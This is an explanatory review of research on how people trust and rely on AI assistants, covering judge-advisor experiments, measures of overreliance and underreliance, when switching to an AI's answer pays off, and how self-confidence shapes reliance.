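# Trust in AI assistants: how task familiarity and self-confidence shape reliance, and when people follow wrong advice

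## What trust and reliance are, and how experiments measure them

An AI assistant is a program that gives a person an answer or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Examples include a chatbot that suggests what a rash might be and a narrower system that predicts which university students will drop out. The person can accept the answer, reject it or check it. Researchers who study trust in AI assistants want to know what determines this choice, and especially why people sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes reject advice that would have helped them.

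Research on trust in machines began with pilots and plant operators, who had to judge when to leave a machine in control. Its standard experiment comes from research on how people use advice from other people. Studies with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025). These studies first used programs that output a single label, and a few researchers have since turned to the large language models behind chatbots.

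### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. For an AI assistant, trust is a person's expectation that it will give good advice, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person then adopts the advice, shifts their own answer towards it or ignores it.

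Lee and See placed several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, which is trust. That attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a machine they don't trust. Someone with an essay due at midnight may distrust what a chatbot writes about history but paste in its paragraph anyway.

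The trust people report only partly predicts how often they follow an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely correlated with how often people followed the advice at r = 0.425, which means the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between trust and reliance among 300 participants.

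Trust and reliance sometimes point in opposite directions. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but turned to them less, partly because approaching an expert has social downsides. Interviews can show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a case in which radiologists judged identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. A fall in reported trust therefore doesn't show that people have stopped taking the advice.

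Researchers use the terms loosely, which makes trust and reliance easy to confuse. Spillner and colleagues call reliance "behavioural trust". *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measured "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to use a system for later tasks, which is much closer to an attitude than to an act.

"Calibration" also has two meanings. In research on confidence, it is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. For example, 70% of the answers a person gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Lee and See use the word for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do, which "well-matched trust" describes less confusingly. They also say that trust has poor resolution when it hardly changes even though the machine's capability varies widely. If an assistant is right 95% of the time about spelling and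 50% of the time about tax law, and a person trusts it about equally on both, that trust does little to help them decide what to do with any one answer.

### The judge–advisor experiment

Most experiments take each participant through the same short sequence many times. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in it on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, made a final prediction, and rated their confidence again. In this judge–advisor design, the participant is the judge, who makes the final decision, and the AI is the advisor. Because participants answer before seeing the advice, experimenters can see what changes afterward, and they can use the first confidence rating to test whether unsure people change more.

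Experimenters also need advice that is wrong fairly often, because participants might as well copy an advisor that is almost always right. Spillner and colleagues asked participants to imagine working in a student support office and to predict, from records of grades, exams, family background and debts, whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. In a pilot study, people got about 70% of these cases right. Simple machine-learning models could get more than 95% right, so the researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance and made it wrong on 4 of the 15 cases, for an accuracy of 73%, close to the participants' own. Participants did not learn after each case whether they had decided correctly.

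*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed the right advice and rejected the wrong advice. Twenty asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Seven used a simulated AI, and in 20 the participants were laypeople or online crowd workers. Most findings in this literature therefore concern untrained people doing an unfamiliar task for modest pay, and they may not apply to doctors or accountants.

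Asking people to write down their own answer before they see advice may change how they respond to it, and people who use a chatbot do not usually do this. One earlier experiment found that answering first made people less likely to accept wrong advice. But when Spillner and colleagues compared people who answered first with people who did not, those who answered first accepted more wrong advice in their task.

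### Advice on the screen from the start, or on request

In the concurrent version of the experiment, the question and the advice appear together. This is closer to ordinary use and saves time, but it leaves no record of what each person would have answered alone. Suppose the assistant suggests a wrong answer, B, and 40 out of 100 people choose it. The advice may have led all 40 to B, or most of them might have chosen it anyway. Researchers can measure the overall effect by having a second group answer without an assistant. If 30 out of 100 people in that group choose B, the advice led about ten more people to choose it, but the comparison can't identify which ten. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can form a prediction of their own, because reliance is hard to make sense of otherwise.

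Another version lets participants decide whether to see the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 80 people judge whether two photographs showed the same man. In half of the trials the AI's verdict was on the screen from the start, and in the other half participants could press a key to see it. They did so on 26.5% of those trials, and they agreed with the verdict more often when they had asked for it than when it was shown automatically.

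The likely reason is that people ask for advice when they are unsure. This makes the design realistic, since people also choose when to open a chatbot, but it makes trials with and without advice hard to compare. When people asked, the faces were probably harder to tell apart, or the person was more doubtful that day. And if participants have not entered an answer before pressing the key, the experimenter again does not know what the advice changed.

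### When the answer is a number

For estimates, researchers measure how far a person moves from the first answer towards the advice, as a fraction of the whole distance:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a person first guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, receives an estimate of 160 from the assistant, and settles on 115. The guess moved by 15, out of the 60 that separated it from the advice, so the weight on advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway to it, and 1 means they adopted it. If the advice equals the first guess, the formula divides by zero and researchers exclude the trial. People overshoot the advice in about 6% of cases, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, and researchers customarily record those weights as 1.

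The average weight of advice in judge–advisor studies is typically around 0.3, so people favour their own estimate over the advisor's. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advisor's estimate when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

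A mean weight of 0.25 can arise because everybody moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or because one person in four adopted it fully and the other three ignored it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats this warning from the psychologists Soll and Larrick. The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the advice, so a weight of 0.8 can be helpful or harmful depending on how accurate the advisor is.

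### When the answer is right or wrong

When a question has a correct answer, the advice is either right or wrong and the person either follows or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is following wrong advice. Underreliance is rejecting right advice when one's own answer is wrong. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors in each individual case, so a person who accepts everything from a good assistant may score well but still overrelies whenever the assistant is wrong.

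The terms overreliance and underreliance describe errors without explaining their causes. Two tendencies can produce these errors. Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement, and it leads to overreliance. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject a machine's advice that would have helped, or that one would have accepted from a person, and it leads to underreliance. A single error is not enough to establish either tendency. For example, someone who knows nothing about plumbing and follows a usually dependable assistant when it is wrong has overrelied on it, but has shown no bias. To demonstrate aversion, an experimenter needs a comparison, such as the same advice presented under a human name.

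Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer, and show that researchers disagree about how to classify some of them. For example, a person may start with a wrong answer, see the assistant give the same wrong answer, and keep it. Ten of the 22 studies follow a scheme that counts this as overreliance. Another ten leave it out because the person may have learned nothing from the assistant. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise states that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree. That seems correct for influence on the answer, but agreement may still make a person more confident in a mistake, and a count restricted to disagreements will miss this effect.

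Researchers who analyze only cases where a person and the AI disagreed usually report how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and how often people kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always switches scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

Cruder measures are common as well. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for two of them. The agreement rate is the number of final answers that match the AI's, divided by all decisions. The switch rate is the number of times people changed their answer to match the AI's, divided only by the decisions on which they had first disagreed with it. A third measure, the override rate, is the share of cases in which people who saw the advice gave a different answer. None of these separates good advice from bad, and no particular rate is the proper one.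 *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists three tests that researchers have used for calling acceptance excessive:

- People accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right.
- They accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones.
- They accept wrong suggestions when they would have been right alone more often than they accept right suggestions when they would have been wrong alone.

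Someone who accepts 90% of the suggestions from a system that is right 80% of the time fails the first of these criteria but may well pass the other two.

All of this concerns errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion. In an error of omission, the person relies on the machine to warn of problems and misses one because no warning comes. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to list the risky clauses in a contract, and does not check the contract for one it left out, makes the same kind of mistake. The judge–advisor design hardly measures such errors, because participants receive advice on every trial.

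### How the denominator changes the result

Two experimenters can observe the same behaviour and report very different rates of overreliance. Suppose an assistant gives wrong answers to 100 questions. A person answers each question first and may then open the assistant, which they do on 50 of them. On 10 of those 50, their first answer already matched the assistant's wrong answer. On the other 40 it differed, and the person switched to the assistant's answer on 20 of these.

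| Denominator | Switches to the wrong answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 20 | 20% |
| The 50 on which the person opened the assistant | 20 | 40% |
| The 40 on which they opened it and their first answer differed | 20 | 50% |

The first rate suits someone who wants to know the total harm, because it takes into account the protection people get from leaving the assistant closed. The last comes closest to measuring how strongly wrong advice influences a person who has reached a different view. Counting every final answer that matches the wrong advice, instead of only switches, gives 30 of the 50 answers given after opening the assistant, or 60%. If the 100 questions were part of a 500-question test with correct advice on the other 400, the same 20 switches would make up 4% of all decisions.

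The face-matching research contains a real example. In a further experiment, Kokje and colleagues used an AI that was wrong on 7.5% of face pairs. When participants could see its verdict from the start, 2.12% of all decisions agreed with a wrong verdict. When they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, they switched to a wrong verdict in 0.9% of all decisions. That figure leaves out another 1.92% of decisions, which had matched the wrong verdict before the participant saw anything. Including them gives 2.82%, which is higher than 2.12%, so overreliance appears to more than halve only if they are left out. The 0.9% is also small largely because wrong verdicts were rare. When a wrong verdict contradicted participants, they switched to it about 16% of the time.

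The experimenters rotated the face pairs through the conditions, and participants working alone reached the same wrong verdicts almost as often as those with the AI's advice, so the AI did not cause all of the 2.12%.

These counts are all designed for a single piece of advice that a person accepts or rejects, but conversations with chatbots seldom work that way. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a reply can be partly right, that a user may keep one sentence and drop the next, and that an early suggestion can shape how the user frames everything after it. They propose comparing users' drafts with their finished texts and recording whether users click through to sources. The few studies they cite on reliance on language models mostly gave people the much simpler task of judging whether a factual statement was true or false.

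## When following the advice is the better choice

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person working alone picks the right one with probability p, and an assistant picks it with probability q. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a question which fools the person is no more likely than any other to fool the assistant. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The assistant is right and the person wrong with probability q(1 − p), and the reverse happens with probability p(1 − q). Given a disagreement, then:

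chance that the assistant is right = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

This is more than one half exactly when q is greater than p. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should switch to the assistant's answer if the assistant is more accurate, and otherwise keep their own. With more than two options, both answers can be wrong, but if their errors are independent, the choice between them still depends on whether q exceeds p.

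If a person is right 70% of the time and an assistant is right 80% of the time, only the assistant is right on 24% of questions, and only the person is right on 14%. The assistant is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, or about 63%. Switching to the assistant's answer is then the better choice, although it will be wrong more than a third of the time. If the person is right 90% of the time, the assistant is right in only 8 of every 26 disagreements, or about 31%, and keeping their own answer is the better choice.

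### How people can misapply the rule

Someone who is right 60% of the time may believe they are right 90% of the time. When the same assistant disagrees with them, they estimate a 31% chance that it is right and reject its answer, but the true chance is 73%. If they do this every time, they stay at 60% accuracy, when switching would have raised it to 80%. They applied the rule correctly but overestimated their own accuracy, so reasoning more carefully about the assistant won't help them.

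People can also misjudge the assistant, for example by trusting it as much on tax law as on spelling. If they answer 70% of tax questions correctly and the assistant answers only 50% correctly, switching to its answers lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points.

A subtler mistake is to rely on the assistant's average accuracy when it is possible to judge case by case. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of routine questions and 65% of unusual ones, in equal numbers, and a person is right on 75% of both. Always following the assistant gives 80% accuracy, while following it only on routine questions gives 85%. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right but errs in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. The paper adds that someone who defers to an assistant based only on its past performance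 can never do better than the assistant.

People can use an assistant's stated confidence to judge when to follow its advice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) asked 110 people which of four colours of dot was most common in a short animation. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, could revise, and then learned the correct answer. Alone they were right 55% of the time. Four groups had an AI that was right 66% of the time, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in some groups than in others. When the confidence was uninformative, participants' final answers were right 67% of the time, about what they would have scored by copying the AI. When it separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, they reached 78%. A fifth group also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but whose confidence was just as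 informative.

People can make nearly the best possible use of advice. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had 132 people identify everyday objects in distorted photographs. Participants improved even with an AI that was less accurate than they were, and scored close to what they would have if they had chosen the right answer every time either they or the AI had it. The researchers credit people's good sense of how well they recognise everyday objects, the need to state a confidence level, and feedback after every trial, but many tasks lack all three.

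### Shared errors, checking and declining to answer

People and AI systems often find the same questions hard. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When one person working alone disagreed with the AI, the researchers added the answer of a second person who had not seen the AI's answer. In the cases where the AI was wrong, this second person disagreed with it only 47% of the time.

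Shared errors leave the comparison of p and q intact, because questions that both get wrong never produce a disagreement on a two-option task. They do change what agreement and disagreement mean. Here are the person who is right 70% of the time and the assistant that is right 80% of the time, first with independent errors and then with many errors in common:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
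|---|---|---|
| Both are wrong | 6% | 15% |
| They disagree | 38% | 20% |
| Assistant is right when they disagree | 63% | 75% |
| Both are right when they agree | 90% | 81% |
| Accuracy if the person always chose correctly between the two answers | 94% | 85% |

When a person and an assistant tend to make the same errors, the person has more reason to switch when the assistant disagrees and less reason to feel reassured when it agrees. The person also gains less from telling the assistant's good advice from its bad advice.

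If the person can check which answer is correct, the value of checking depends on how likely they would otherwise be to get it wrong. Suppose a mistake costs $10 and a check always reveals the right answer. In the independent case above, switching after a disagreement leaves a 37% risk of error, so a check is worth up to $3.70. After an agreement, the risk is about 10%, so a check is worth about $1. If the assistant were right 99% of the time, a check after a disagreement would be worth only about 23 cents.

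Even an assistant that is usually wrong can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 possible labels and an AI that is right 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people see at once whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% by accepting the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise doing the work themselves. Someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. Both would have ignored the AI if they had only compared its accuracy with their own. Few real tasks allow such easy checking. People can easily verify a path drawn through a maze, but a list of the factors behind a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend doesn't show whether the prediction is true.

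The choice changes again when people can leave a question blank. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two, and a blank scores nothing. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. The 70% person should answer when working alone. But after a disagreement with the 80% assistant, the better of the two answers has only a 63% chance of being right, so the advice helps by showing the person that they should leave the question blank.

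### Why following a wrong answer can be reasonable

Researchers usually count every wrong answer a person follows as overreliance, even when nobody in that person's position could have spotted the error. Fok and Weld object to this. They imagine a person who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, taking the AI's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They also imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so a researcher who grades by outcome must call the same decision appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

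Fok and Weld call grading by the result "outcome-graded reliance". They prefer "strategy-graded reliance", under which accepting advice is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person would. This seems to me the right standard for judging a person's decision, but it is harder to apply. An experimenter who knows the correct answers can grade outcomes immediately, but grading a strategy requires estimating how accurate this person and this assistant are on this kind of question. Under this standard, people are still at fault if they ignore an obvious warning sign in the question or skip a ten-second check, because they could easily have been better informed.

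### Measures that still reveal poor reliance

If following one wrong answer proves little, researchers need measures that cover many decisions. Net accuracy compares how often people are right with the advice to how often they, or the assistant, would be right alone. In the earlier example, the person is right 60% of the time and the assistant 80%. If the person switches to the assistant's answer whenever they disagree, their accuracy rises by 20 points, even though they follow all the wrong advice that contradicts them. Never switching would keep them from abandoning a right answer for a wrong one, but their accuracy would stay at 60%.

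How people perform relative to the assistant also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some studies only compare people with AI to people without it. By that measure, someone whose accuracy rises from 60% to 65% with an assistant that is 80% accurate has improved, despite missing most of the available benefit.

The other measure is the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Berger and colleagues calculated both rates for disagreements, using more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. When it was right and contradicted them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong and contradicted them, they adopted its answer 20% of the time. They write final accuracy as

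pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

where H is the rate of following right advice and F the rate of following wrong advice, both when the two disagree. The terms cover the cases where both were right at the start, where the person rightly held firm, and where the person rightly switched.

Berger and colleagues then use signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The ability to tell good advice from bad is z(H) − z(F), and the general reluctance to take advice is −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give an ability score of about 0.43, where zero would mean no ability to discriminate, and a reluctance score of about 0.63, where a positive score means that people lean towards rejecting advice. These people were poor at telling good advice from bad and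 took too little advice, though the datasets varied. On fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people were right only slightly more than half the time, accepting more advice would have helped a great deal.

How reluctant people should be to follow advice depends on the consequences of errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to checking AI-assisted work, describes overreliance as having a threshold for accepting the work that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as having one that is too strict.

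A person's overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a person accepts 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. They respond appropriately in 62 cases, accepting 56 right answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones. If they start accepting 80% of each, the score rises to 68. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons, but for this reason it cautions against concluding that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

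The gap can mislead as well. Someone who always follows a better assistant has a gap of zero, which is a fault only if the cases contained some sign of when to refuse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* calculates what an ideal decision-maker with the same information would score. It then divides a person's shortfall from that score into a loss from following too much or too little advice and a loss from following it on the wrong cases. In the earlier example of routine and unusual questions, the ideal person switches in about 39% of disagreements and scores 85%. Someone who switches equally often but at random scores 77%, and all of their loss comes from following advice on the wrong cases.

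### Overconfidence and underused advice in fact-checking

Under the switching rule, people may reject good advice because they overrate themselves or because they underrate the assistant. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material, about 65% of which were true. Beside each statement they saw a probability that it was true, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated without internet access and the researchers had calibrated against the correct answers. Participants could search the web. They gave their own probability on a slider and then saw the correct answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with the accuracy of their probabilities.

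Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. When the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. But when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed its advice.

In September 2024, another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each under five arrangements. They were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's probability for every statement, and 68.9% when they knew only the overall share of true statements. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI's answer was used wherever its confidence was high and people judged the rest with its probabilities in view. It was 74.7% when people judged the rest without seeing the probabilities, so nearly all of that gain came from dividing the statements between the AI and people.

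To find out why people underused the AI, the researchers used the answers people gave without it to estimate how good their own information was, and then estimated how strongly each source moved their final answers. An ideal reasoner with two independent sources would give each a weight of 1. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own information 1.6. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI rates a statement 80% likely to be true, and a person's own evidence points to 30%. Weights of 1 give a 63% chance that the statement is true, so the person should answer "true". With the participants' weights, the chance comes out at 44%, and they answer "false".

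Correcting only participants' overweighting of their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting only their underweighting of the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points. Their stated certainty is consistent with overweighting their own information. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

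The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it assumes that all participants combined information in the same way. Its results may also not apply to experts. Earlier work by Agarwal and others found the opposite in professional radiologists, who gave their own information a weight of 0.87 and the AI 0.26. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it.

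As assistants improve, people lose more accuracy by underusing them. The August 2026 version also tests GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly with web access. If people responded to its probabilities the way they responded to GPT-4o's, they would be right 83.0% of the time, more often than in 2024 but less often than Sol alone.

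## How confidence in one's own judgement affects reliance

To decide whether to follow an assistant that disagrees with them, people need some idea of how often they themselves are right. Hardly anyone keeps a record of this, so they go by how sure they feel. That feeling can mislead them, as it did many of the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

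The classic experiments on self-confidence and reliance used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee ran four of them for a doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Lee and Neville Moray published an article under the same title in 1994. Operators could let each of the plant's three automatic controllers run or do its job by hand. Lee introduced faults, some brief and some continuous. As they worked, operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

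The effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. In the second experiment, trust and self-confidence together matched how operators divided the work between themselves and the machine. In outline, the model predicts an operator's behaviour on each trial like this:

use of automatic control = a × (use on the previous trial) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + random error

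If an operator rates trust at 7 out of 10 and self-confidence at 5, the difference is +2, which pushes the operator towards automatic control. If a fault then lowers trust to 4, the difference becomes −1 and pushes the operator towards manual control. But if the operator runs the plant badly by hand and self-confidence falls to 3, the difference becomes +1 and pushes the operator back towards automatic control, even though the machine has not become any more trustworthy. The first term makes these changes gradual, because operators tend to carry on as before.

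The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. That is a close fit for a model of human choices, but it isn't due only to trust and self-confidence. The model also includes what the operator did last time and the operator's standing preference for one kind of control, which would each predict a good deal if operators seldom changed their habits. In the third experiment, the same pattern appeared with different faults, and operators' standing preferences matched their general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators monitored a controller more often when they distrusted it, so low trust led to more checking as well as more manual control.

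Later researchers condensed the result into a rule of thumb, which Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016) give in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*: people whose confidence in doing a task exceeds their trust in the machine will often do it themselves. The rule would help explain why trust questionnaires predict reliance so poorly, because two people who trust an assistant equally may differ in how much they trust themselves.

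Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the rule in three further experiments. In a warehouse-management task, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it also did not lower their self-confidence, as the rule would require for use to change. In a second task, participants detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed at the easiest and hardest levels. In the third experiment, use was influenced by how heavy people felt their workload was and by changes in the gap between their trust and self-confidence. This suggests that people sometimes hand over a task because they are busy, regardless of how confident they are in their own ability.

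### Self-confidence and confidence in the AI

In a plant or a warehouse, the operator chooses who does the work. An AI assistant usually offers an answer, which the person can inspect before deciding whether to use it. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, studied this kind of choice with chess puzzles. They gave 100 people who knew the rules of chess 30 positions each, all with a forced win four moves away. For half of the participants, the AI gave good suggestions 80% of the time for the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time for the last ten. The other half had the poor AI first and the good one second.

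A separate paper, *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), describes the procedure. Participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final move. A good suggestion was the best move according to the chess program Stockfish, and a bad one was the seventh best, which always left the player at a disadvantage. Participants then learned whether their final move was advantageous, and rated how good they were at making chess moves and how good the AI was. An advantageous move earned five points, a disadvantageous one lost five, and a score above 40 won a prize. Participants who copied every suggestion would have scored about 30 in one group and −30 in the other, so they had to reject some advice to win the prize.

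Chong and colleagues found that people's confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, guided whether they accepted or rejected its suggestions. People also often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes. The researchers describe a vicious cycle in which the AI's poor performance lowered participants' self-confidence, and because less confident people accepted more suggestions, they kept relying on bad advice.

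The feedback in the experiment made this mistake easy to make. A player might find a good move, give it up for the AI's bad one, and then read that the final move was disadvantageous, without being told that the first move was good. The player could reasonably conclude that they are poor at judging chess moves, since they failed to recognize that the AI's suggestion was bad. Their error is to respond by following the AI more. Feedback on the first move as well would have shown them that they were right before they took the advice.

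The finding that confidence in the AI makes no difference has not held up well in other studies, even from the same laboratory. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* summarises a companion study by that laboratory, in which people designed trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs, with suggestions from an AI. Confidence in the AI and self-confidence both affected whether designers accepted a suggestion, but in opposite directions. Self-confidence also followed a different pattern, as it did not respond to the AI's accuracy at first and then fell when that accuracy changed, whether for better or worse.

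With generative AI, people can also choose whether to ask for advice at all. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had 200 US adults plan a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI on seven-point scales. They then wrote the plan, and could press a button to see advice from OpenAI's GPT-4. Everyone who pressed it saw the same prewritten prompt and answer, so skill at prompting could not affect the results.

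Participants asked for advice on 81% of the events. They asked more often when they had low confidence in themselves or high confidence in the AI, and the two effects were about equally strong. Each standard deviation increase in self-confidence was associated with odds of asking about 0.19 times as high, and each standard deviation increase in confidence in the AI with odds about five times as high. Lee's comparison of trust with self-confidence fits these results better than the chess finding does.

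Self-confidence was much less related to how people used the advice once they saw it. Colombatto and colleagues scored how closely each plan resembled the AI's text, from 0 to 1. Among people who had asked for advice, an extra standard deviation of self-confidence was associated with a score only 0.03 lower. More than half of their plans scored above 0.8, compared with 5% of the plans people wrote without asking for advice. Many participants who asked seem to have largely adopted the AI's text, however confident they had been beforehand.

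*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study in which 27 master's students had to work out the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the answer of an AI that they believed to be right about 76% of the time. On the 206 trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, students adopted it 81.8% of the time when they had given the lowest confidence rating and 35.9% of the time when they had given the highest.

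For each additional point of confidence, the odds that a student adopted the AI's answer were 0.58 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an adoption rate of 81.8% means odds of about 4.5 to 1. Multiplying by 0.58 gives odds of 2.6 to 1, or an adoption rate of about 72%, for someone one point more confident. The analysis adjusts for whether the student's first answer and the AI's answer were correct. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and their sample was narrow, with only 27 students, all from science and engineering. The result is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the planning and chess studies.

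The main evidence from outside the laboratory is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by a team from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. The 319 knowledge workers surveyed gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. Workers who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more critical thinking, while those who were more confident in the AI reported less. These findings rely on the workers' own accounts, and people who think well of their abilities may also think well of how carefully they check things. The survey could not establish whether workers with more confidence in themselves caught more of the AI's errors.

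None of these studies assigned people their level of self-confidence, so the link between low self-confidence and reliance is a correlation in all of them. The chess experiment controlled the AI's accuracy, so it is good evidence that a poor advisor can lower people's self-confidence, but weaker evidence that lower self-confidence then caused them to accept more advice. A hard puzzle could both make a player doubtful and leave them without a good move of their own. Experience could similarly explain stable differences between people. Someone who has organised twenty staff retreats may be self-confident because of that experience, but skip the advice because they already have a checklist. Still, the pattern appears in process control, chess, event planning and visual puzzles, and it is what one would expect if people tried to apply the switching rule using their feeling of confidence as a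 stand-in for their accuracy.

### When confidence is a good guide

Feeling sure is useful only if people are right more often when they feel sure. Suppose three people each answer 70% of questions correctly alone and have an assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each feels sure about half of the questions, and for simplicity, the assistant is equally accurate on both halves. They keep their own answer when they feel sure and take the assistant's when they don't.

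| | Right alone when sure | Right alone when unsure | Accuracy with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence tracks accuracy | 90% | 50% | 85% |
| Confidence is unrelated to accuracy | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Confidence is misplaced | 60% | 80% | 70% |

The first person scores higher than the assistant because they keep their own answers only on the questions they are good at. The second would do better, scoring 80%, if they ignored how sure they felt and copied the assistant every time. The third gains nothing from the assistant. Even the first person would stay at 70% if they felt sure about every question.

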